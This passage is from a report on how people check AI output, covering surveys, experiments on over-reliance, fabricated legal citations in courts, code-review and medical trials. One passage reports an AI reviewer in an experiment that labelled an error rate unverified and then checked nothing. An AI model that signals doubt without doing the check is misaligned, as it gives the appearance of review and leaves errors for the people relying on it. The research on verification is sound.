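- Someone must have checked every draft thoroughly. If the checks find only 80 per cent of errors, 140 clean results leave about 2.6 per cent possible. If nobody checked and nobody complained, the record proves almost nothing.
- The drafts must be independent of one another. Lijo's 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company accounts, so he calls his own count generous.
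- The next draft must be of the same kind, from the same model. A hundred clean meeting summaries are no evidence about a contract, and a new version of the model starts a new count.

Reviewers also become less watchful after a long run without finding errors, so their later checks may be worse than their earlier ones.

### How often people check, and why

In a survey of 15,060 people in 15 countries, the consultancy EY (2025) found that 31 per cent worldwide check what AI produces for them. The figure was 42 per cent in South Korea, 24 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in both France and Sweden. EY's other figures give little support to the suggestion in The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* that Americans may check less because they find AI useful and accurate. In the United States, 74 per cent said that AI understands what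 they need, compared with 73 per cent worldwide. In France only 70 per cent said so, yet people there checked even less than Americans.

These figures are weak evidence about how often people check. Respondents were given the statement "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability" (translated from EY's German slides). Someone might check out of habit without agreeing that they have to, or agree but check only once a month. The poll of American workers mentioned earlier used a different question and gave the opposite impression, with most saying they take extra care over AI-assisted work. EY also sells advice on adopting AI, and nobody observed the respondents at work.

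Experiments can show what makes people check more or less. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort checking took. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five.

When participants saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Tracing the route took more work there, though the AI was no less accurate. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance, because people could follow the line to see where it went through a wall. In the small and medium mazes, highlighting made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, probably because following them was about as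 much work as solving the maze. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

In the largest mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

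The experiments broadly support the cost model, but a maze has one right answer, and a wrong route visibly breaks the rules. Errors in text are rarely that easy to see. The review of later research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found a similar difference with chatbots. Source citations and noticeable inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The review suggests that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it seem complete.

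People don't always check answers, even when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others never checked. This difference depended mainly on their prior attitudes, such as how far they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answers themselves.

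The cost model can account for this even though everyone faced the same errors and had the same tools. Participants received 10p per question answered, and apparently no more for a right answer than a wrong one, so people who wanted to finish quickly lost no money by skipping the checks. People who face the same costs can also decide differently if they hold different beliefs about q, and some of those who always checked had assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

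Beliefs also mattered in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026), a conjoint experiment that showed 1,417 people in Germany AI search answers about the 2024 European elections. A conjoint experiment varies several features of each item at once to measure how much each one affects people's choices. This one varied the topic, whether the answer was true, whether it carried a warning to verify it, and which sources it cited. Neither the warnings nor the citations made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. People were more likely to do so when they already doubted the answer, and less likely when it cited a highly credible source.

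A citation makes an answer easier to check, which should encourage checking, but it also makes an error seem less likely, which should discourage it. Inferring that an error is less likely is reasonable only if the source supports the answer, and the reader can't know this without opening the source. The experiment measured what people said they would verify, and they may verify less when they have to do the work.

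### Sensible skipping and misjudged risk

Skipping a check is sensible if the reviewer would still skip it after learning how likely an error really is and how much harm it would do. The outcome of a single case doesn't show whether skipping the check was sensible, because a sensible skip will sometimes let an error through and a reckless one will usually do no harm.

Even in a careful study, it can be hard to tell whether people trusted AI too much or had good reason not to check its output thoroughly. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Lijo reanalyses, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers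 per hundred people, so using AI on this task saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. That would be a bad trade for most clients. The published data are consistent with the consultants trusting GPT-4 too much, but also with their judging correctly that a wrong answer in an experiment would do them little harm.

Lijo could separate the two in AI reviewers by changing only what they believed about the error rate. He gave them 40 drafts, 30 per cent of which contained an error. When he told them the true rate, all of them checked and no error escaped. When he told them it was 3 per cent, they looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. By the experiment's accounting, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure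 whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so errors escaped only when they hadn't looked up such a line. Lijo also told some reviewers to treat the claimed rate as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

This was one AI model following prices set out in its instructions, and people might behave differently. Lijo also wrote the paper alone, with substantial help from Claude. But Blanchard and colleagues make the same distinction for people, who may doubt an answer without checking it. A reviewer who writes "figures to be confirmed" at the top of a draft has recorded a doubt but has not yet reduced the risk.

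Underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's search model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per draft overall, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses about seven. These figures assume that both reviewers do some checking, but they support checking a little too much when the error rate is unknown. Underestimating may also be more common, since *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know.

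General warnings do little to correct such beliefs. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, such a description gives a reviewer a reason to check some lines before others. But none of the studies in the review compared error-prone content with safer content in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people naturally check figures and citations, for example, more closely than other parts of an answer.

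Reviewers can collect this information themselves by occasionally doing a thorough check of a draft they would normally have approved after a quick look, and noting what kind of error they find, if any. An organisation can do the same more systematically by sampling finished work. If reviewers find three wrong figures and no wrong names in twenty of these checks, they should spend their next five spare minutes on the figures. The error rate for names could still be as high as 14 per cent after twenty clean results, though, so they should also check any name where a mistake would have serious consequences.

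## Checking facts, sources and reasoning

Verification needs evidence from outside the output, and it helps to gather that evidence in a fixed order:

1. Split the output into separate claims. One sentence can hold several.
2. Mark the claims that carry the conclusion, which are the ones that would change the reader's decision if they turned out to be false.
3. Trace each marked claim to a source outside the output.
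4. Open the source, find the passage and see whether it says what the output claims.
5. Recompute any figure that comes from other figures.
6. Test the inference by looking for a case in which the evidence is true but the conclusion is false.
7. Go through the source material and note anything important that the output leaves out.

Reviewers split the text into claims first because different kinds of claim need different tests. Naito (2026) compares AI text with a thermometer in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about overloaded reviewers. People reading a thermometer already know that the number is a temperature, but with AI text they must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion, a narrative or a calculation. A fact has to be true and a calculation correct, whereas an inference has to be plausible. A reviewer who has looked up a fact therefore still has to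 check whether the advice in the next sentence follows from it.

### A paragraph with three faults

Suppose a university librarian asks a chatbot for a paragraph about AI text on Wikipedia for a student handout. The chatbot's draft is invented for this example, but it describes a real review. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, reports what it found when it examined their articles.

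In 2025 Wiki Education ran 3,078 new Wikipedia articles through an AI detector, which flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 per cent. About 7 per cent of the flagged articles cited sources that do not exist, while more than two-thirds included claims that their cited sources did not support. Students can therefore protect themselves by checking that every source is real and supports the claim it is cited for.

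The librarian counts six claims: that such articles are common, that the detector examined 3,078 articles, that it flagged 178, that this is 8.5 per cent, that most of the 178 cited sources that don't exist, and that students should check whether sources are real. She marks the last claim because students will act on it, and the one before it because the last depends on it. She also marks the opening sentence because it may affect whether students use Wikipedia at all.

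She then opens Wiki Education's own account. Only 7 per cent of the flagged articles had fake sources. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. The draft wrongly applies the two-thirds figure to fake sources. If she had skimmed the page for "fake sources" and "two-thirds", she would have found both within a few lines of each other and might have ticked the claim. It is safer to copy out the sentence that is supposed to support a claim and compare the two.

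The percentage takes a few seconds to check. Dividing 178 by 3,078 gives 5.8 per cent, not 8.5. She takes both numbers from the source, because dividing the draft's own numbers would show only whether the draft's figures were consistent with each other.

To test the advice, she imagines an article whose sources all exist but do not contain what the article attributes to them. A student who followed the advice would trust the article. One such case would be enough to show that the advice is unsafe, and the source shows that such cases are typical.

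Finally, she reads the account from the beginning to see what the draft left out, and finds that all 3,078 articles came from Wiki Education's own programmes for new contributors. They are weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, so she has to cut the draft's opening sentence. Checking the draft's numbers would not have revealed this omission. In a summary of a patient's notes, leaving out an allergy could do more harm than getting a date wrong.

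In 2025 Wiki Education ran 3,078 articles by its own new contributors through an AI detector, which flagged 178 (5.8 per cent). Only 7 per cent of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds included information missing from the source they cited. Reviewers therefore need to open the source and find the statement before relying on it.

### What failed in the Wikipedia articles

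About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, meaning the cited source did not contain the information. The staff had expected to find invented sources instead. Wiki Education's two-thirds figure is a share of articles, not of cited claims.

A claim may be true even if the cited source does not support it. A reviewer therefore needs to determine whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it, or does not mention it. If the source does not mention the claim, the reviewer can look for a better source or delete the sentence, but should not keep the citation just because the claim sounds right.

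Repairing the articles probably took far longer than the contributors had spent on them. Wiki Education believes its staff could have researched and written the articles in less time than it takes to verify AI drafts. In later courses, it let instructors restore text the detector had flagged if they could vouch for its accuracy and find each fact in the cited source. Many instructors who tried this came to agree that the text was unverifiable.

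These results come from new editors using the chatbots of 2025 or earlier. The detector may also have picked out the articles that people had edited least. Wiki Education did not report the same check on articles without AI text, so its figures don't show how much worse the flagged articles were than other beginners' work. Checking only that the cited sources existed would have exposed about a dozen of the 178 articles, while well over a hundred failed when somebody read the sources.

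### Independent and circular checks

A check is independent if it would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. A circular check relies on the output itself, or on whatever produced it, so it tends to repeat any error.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model whether it is sure | Whether it stands by its answer | Whether the answer is right |
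| Asking a second model, without sources | Whether the two models agree | Whether both make the same mistake |
| Finding that a cited source exists | That the model did not invent it | Whether it supports the claim |
| Finding the claim on another website | That someone else has published it | Whether both copied it from one place |
| Reading the cited passage | Whether the passage supports the claim | Whether the rest of the source limits it, and whether the source is right |
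| Recomputing from the source's figures | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether these are the right figures to use |

Asking a model whether it is sure can help when it then finds a mistake. But if it answers yes, the reviewer learns very little, because the model had the same information when it made the claim. A second model may catch some errors the first one missed, though it can also invent support for them. Naito objects that a reviewer who approves work because an AI checker passed it, without verifying the checker, certifies something nobody has reviewed.

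AI can help more safely by finding the passage a person needs to read. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of help with an AI explanation. They gave 162 people in the United States tables of answers that an AI system had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. The researchers had planted plausible errors, so on average 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect.

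The researchers randomly gave a third of participants the full article, a third the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third an AI explanation of the answer. The study therefore measures how each kind of information affected decisions, not which kind people would have chosen. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of answers were wrong.

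| Supporting information | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 sec | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 sec | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 sec | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

People given an explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. They were no less confident than the others and had more trust in the AI that produced the answers. Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups, at 81 to 86 per cent. The explanation group approved almost all the answers, and since 70 per cent of them were right, its overall accuracy concealed how many errors it missed. An organisation that tests its reviewers should therefore measure how many errors they catch as well as how often they are right.

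Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. The researchers had instructed it to justify whichever answer it was given. Even so, it sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong. The experiment is good evidence against relying on an AI's defence of an answer, but weaker evidence against asking an AI to look for faults, which the researchers did not test.

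The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with an explanation. They also did better than the paragraph group, though that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs are often enough to confirm a place name, but paragraphs chosen because they resemble the answer are unlikely to show what it omits. The participants were members of the public with little stake in the result, so professionals who know the material may check more carefully.

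### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to show that the law supports their argument. These citations are easy to look up, but judges keep receiving invented ones, like those in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, and invented quotations from real cases.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by the French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, is the fullest record of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the list had reached 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so the list tripled in less than ten months.

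A report that courts had punished 2,184 lawyers would cite a real source for a false claim. Among the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers, and Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of those 587. The total is also a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fakes probably go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Some of its growth may come from courts checking more carefully.

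Fake citations look convincing partly because real ones follow a fixed format. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026), Charlotin says that AI can easily fill in the template and that no lawyer knows every past case. A fake may also fit the argument better than any real case does. *Noland v. Land* (California Court of Appeal, 2025) quotes another court's remark that AI is more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones clearly meet the user's request. A citation that supports the argument exactly as the writer hoped therefore deserves more suspicion.

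*Noland* also shows how a lawyer can check a document without gaining any independent evidence. The plaintiff's lawyer drafted his briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. In his opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated, although most of the cases were real. The check was even more circular in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. When the court and the other side questioned the lawyers' cases, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin.

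Checking that each case exists would have exposed the fakes in *Mata* but missed most of those in *Noland*. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a commercial analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, which classed 53 per cent as invented cases, 26 per cent as misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent as false quotations. Checking only that cases exist could therefore miss almost half of the errors. The true share may be higher, because invented cases are the easiest errors for a court to spot and the data exclude errors that nobody spotted.

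A trial judge has also missed invented cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals reviewed an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The order relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have prepared it, as judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to do (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). She had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Comparing the order with that filing would have shown that the citations matched, but not that the cases were invented, because both documents seem to have come from her.

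When the wife pointed out on appeal that the order cited fake cases, the lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven of them to cases that did not exist and four to real but irrelevant cases. The appeal judges cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the rules allowed. They made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief. *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a case a year later in which the same court dealt with another trial order drafted by a party's lawyer and containing hallucinated authority.

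### What a signature requires

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, regardless of who or what wrote it. In *Noland*, the California Court of Appeal held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". It did not excuse ignorance of AI's tendency to invent sources. In a passage quoted by the Texas prosecutors' association TDCAA (2025), the court explained that lawyers must read the authorities they cite to determine whether those authorities support the point. Taken literally, this bars lawyers from relying on either a chatbot or a human assistant for that check.

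The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar view when it barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that her AI-assisted submissions cited non-existent cases, fictitious paragraphs in real judgments, and real judgments that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted her argument. The court said that she should have checked every reference and argument against an authoritative source, such as its own case database, and that even a "cursory" search would have exposed many of the errors. To notice that a judgment contradicted her argument, though, she would have had to read it.

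UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but lawyers still have to read the cases the tools cite.

A signature also has to reflect an actual review. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York lawyer whose typed signature appeared on papers containing a chatbot's leftover remark that it had produced "a revised and more coherent version of the text". He had let others use his electronic filing account to submit documents that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court treated this as abandoning duties that a lawyer cannot delegate.

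### After a claim fails

A reviewer who finds an error also needs to work out what else depends on it. In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk had checked the draft independently, but the corrections came from the system that had made the errors, and nobody checked them.

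In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order named the wrong parties, misquoted the law and cited a case that did not exist. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026) reports that he later said a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that posting the draft was "a lapse in human oversight". He replaced the order within days, but the replacement still cited a case that appears not to exist, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025).

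Wingate maintained that the errors had not affected his reasoning. An appeal court disagreed and took the case away from him in October 2026, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judges acted partly because of serious errors of law, but The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) also quotes their complaint that he had "merely excised" the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. In a case that Vaquill describes, an Oregon court similarly objected when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support.

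A reviewer who removes a false claim should therefore check whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. If the librarian had changed only "most of the flagged articles" to "7 per cent of the flagged articles", every figure about fake sources would have been right, but the handout would still have told students to make the wrong check.

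## Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can run many checks without running the one that would expose the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens by recording 36 people reviewing an AI agent's code.

Each person completed six short Python programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. Participants had to run some automatic tests before submitting their work. The silent defects passed these tests, though the instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

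### Where the reviews broke down

The study produced 71 silent-defect cases with a known result. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40, they checked something that the task specifically called for, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. They repaired two more by another route, which makes 28 repairs, or 39 per cent. The other 43 reviews failed at different points:

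| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't repair it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, nobody tested a specific requirement. When people did a general check, they typically reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

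The billing task shows why such checks achieve so little. The program had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member is charged £40 and fully refunded, the total should be zero, but the program gives £40. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, but it wouldn't reveal the error either, because it doesn't test how the code handles refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the defect immediately, as does reading the code that handles refunds.

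A reviewer can find a test like that by taking one requirement, imagining code that breaks it, and looking for an input on which the broken and correct code would give different answers. One participant did this on a task about merging duplicate labels. The program was supposed to treat capital and lowercase letters alike, and the participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test this. The program failed as soon as the participant tried an input that did.

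Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and 9 of the 12 people who encountered its silent defect repaired it. Only 1 of 12 repaired the defect in the hardest task, a program that merged overlapping class times. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten became a single booking. Someone could test overlapping classes, then classes an hour apart, and get the right answer both times. The overall figure of 39 per cent is an average over these particular defects, so a different set could have given a much higher or lower one.

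The five people who produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it had the wrong answer on their screens. Doctors have a similar difficulty. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had an AI system wrongly sort fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The doctors treated the patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but they struggled to learn this. Writing down the expected answer before running a test may help, since a reviewer who has written "£0" is less likely to accept "£40".

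### What went with catching a defect

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had missed a defect. They rated how confident they were that the finished code met every requirement, and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the missed cases that had a rating. In the first round, the average rating was 4.30 for silent defects they had repaired and 4.12 for those they had missed. Wrong advice can even make people more confident. In a pilot study of 50 general practitioners, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, incorrect AI advice about skin lesions lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 points and raised the doctors' confidence by 5.7.

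Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Some of the difference may also be hindsight, since finding a bug makes people feel thorough. Even so, it seems more useful for reviewers to ask themselves before signing off whether they checked as carefully as usual than whether they are sure.

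Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped people who missed it. The billing task also had the shortest average time of the six, at 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate. People who caught defects spent a larger share of their time without typing (62 per cent, against 43 per cent), possibly because they were reading the code or thinking about it.

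Knowing Python helped reviewers repair silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating to agents every day may give someone little practice in working out how a refund should affect a bill.

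Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The repair rate then rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (91 per cent, down from 92), but they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of cases, up from 31. More of their checks were also relevant to the task, though that improvement could be due to chance. One participant said that failing a task had suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Every participant received the feedback, so practice alone might explain the gains.

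A visible failure seems to have made people more alert for only a short time. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole study, people caught about 40 per cent of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

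These tasks were short and had planted defects, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. Real programs are larger and their defects are less clear-cut, which probably makes review harder. But programmers at work usually know what their software is for, and may care more about whether its output is correct.

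### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the oldest explanation for why reviewers miss errors. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military attributed this bias to how people allocate their limited attention, which they direct elsewhere when a machine appears to be handling the task.

Automation bias fits the six cases in which participants ran only the required tests, and perhaps those in which they asked the agent to check itself. It fits the other failures less well. In 14 of the 43 missed cases, participants looked for evidence about a specific requirement, which is the opposite of automation bias, but then tested the wrong thing, misread the result or failed to make the repair.

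Medical trials provide a more direct test because researchers can decide which advice is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for one such trial, involving doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

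The effect on doctors who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger, because the scores cover all six cases and only three contained errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

But the trial had no group without AI, so its result combines the harm of being misled with the loss of a correct hint that the other group received. A doctor who missed a diagnosis after bad advice counts towards the difference even if they would have missed it without AI.

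Studies that record people's answers before and after they see the advice avoid this problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists used AI support to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial by the model's developers that compared pathologists' readings with and without the model's help.

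Their results look wildly inconsistent until one sees what each rate is a share of:

| Task | Harmful switches to wrong advice | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions where the harm was most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35% of the 48 where the doctor was right and the AI wrong |
| Tumour cell estimates | 38 | 7% of 560 | Not reported |
| Lung pathology | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | 10% of the 120 where the AI was wrong |

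The share of all decisions measures an arrangement's total harm, and it will be low whenever the AI is usually right. The last column better shows how people respond to errors. A hospital that reported only the 2.3 per cent would suggest that its doctors hardly ever follow bad advice, when they followed it a third of the time that it contradicted their own correct answer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with much higher figures. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. As with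 the Python programmers, skill in the task gave some protection, though even the experts did badly when the suggestion was wrong.

Automation may not be the only reason reviewers miss errors. *Do as AI say*, an earlier set of experiments, labelled some diagnostic advice as coming from an AI system and some from a human colleague. Doctors often failed to reject inaccurate advice under either label. People may tend to agree with advice whatever its source, in which case replacing an AI draft with a junior colleague's would not remove the problem.

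Not all studies find that doctors adopt what a model gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

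### Polish and the appearance of evidence

Reviewers may also miss errors because they take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. This is often reasonable with human work, because a colleague who took care over the sentences may also have taken care over the facts. But a language model writes smoothly whether or not it has the facts right, so its fluency doesn't help a reviewer judge accuracy.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what software practitioners write about reviewing code, reports complaints that AI code is harder to review because it looks clean and conventional. In Anthropic's conversation data, people question finished-looking artifacts slightly less, which would also fit this explanation.

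There is no direct evidence that fluent writing makes reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but says that none of the studies it identified had tested it. A proper test would put the same errors into polished and clumsy versions of a text and compare how many errors people caught in each. The experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people with an AI explanation caught far fewer wrong answers, comes closer to such a test, but an explanation adds arguments as well as polish. The mammogram experiment shows that large effects don't require fluency, because the suggestion there was only a category, with no prose.

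The evidence about apparent support is stronger. Chanda and colleagues asked their doctors to judge whether each cited source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. This judgement went with a large difference in what they did next:

| | Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Doctor right, AI wrong: switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
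| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a source seemed to support the AI's answer, doctors accepted more of its correct answers and far more of its wrong ones. Under the signal detection model that Woods suggested, they needed less evidence to accept an answer, but there is no sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

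The doctors had reason to trust the sources. The AI answered 93 per cent of questions correctly when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66 per cent when they didn't. But a supporting source could still mislead doctors in the minority of cases where the answer was wrong. The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the researchers did not choose at random which answers would appear supported. Some doctors may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the source generously.

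A reviewer who checks a source only for agreement with the answer will often find that it seems to agree. Reviewers can guard against this by looking in the source for a reason the answer might be wrong, such as an exception for a certain kind of patient.

### When errors are rare

When nearly every output is correct, a reviewer has less reason to look for errors and less reason to trust her sense that something is wrong. Suppose something feels wrong to her about 80 per cent of defective drafts and 10 per cent of sound ones. If half of 100 drafts are defective, she will have this feeling about 40 defective drafts and five sound ones, so it will be right 89 per cent of the time. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 are defective, she will have it about eight defective drafts and 99 sound ones, so it will be right only 7 per cent of the time. After investigating dozens of false alarms, she may well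 start to ignore the feeling. She will then miss a larger share of errors, even though she senses them as well as before.

Several of the programmers' remarks fit this account. One person interviewed before the main experiment said they examined an AI system's work at first but stopped thinking about it once it was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after a single correct output is also consistent with this account, but it is little evidence of what happens after a thousand correct outputs.

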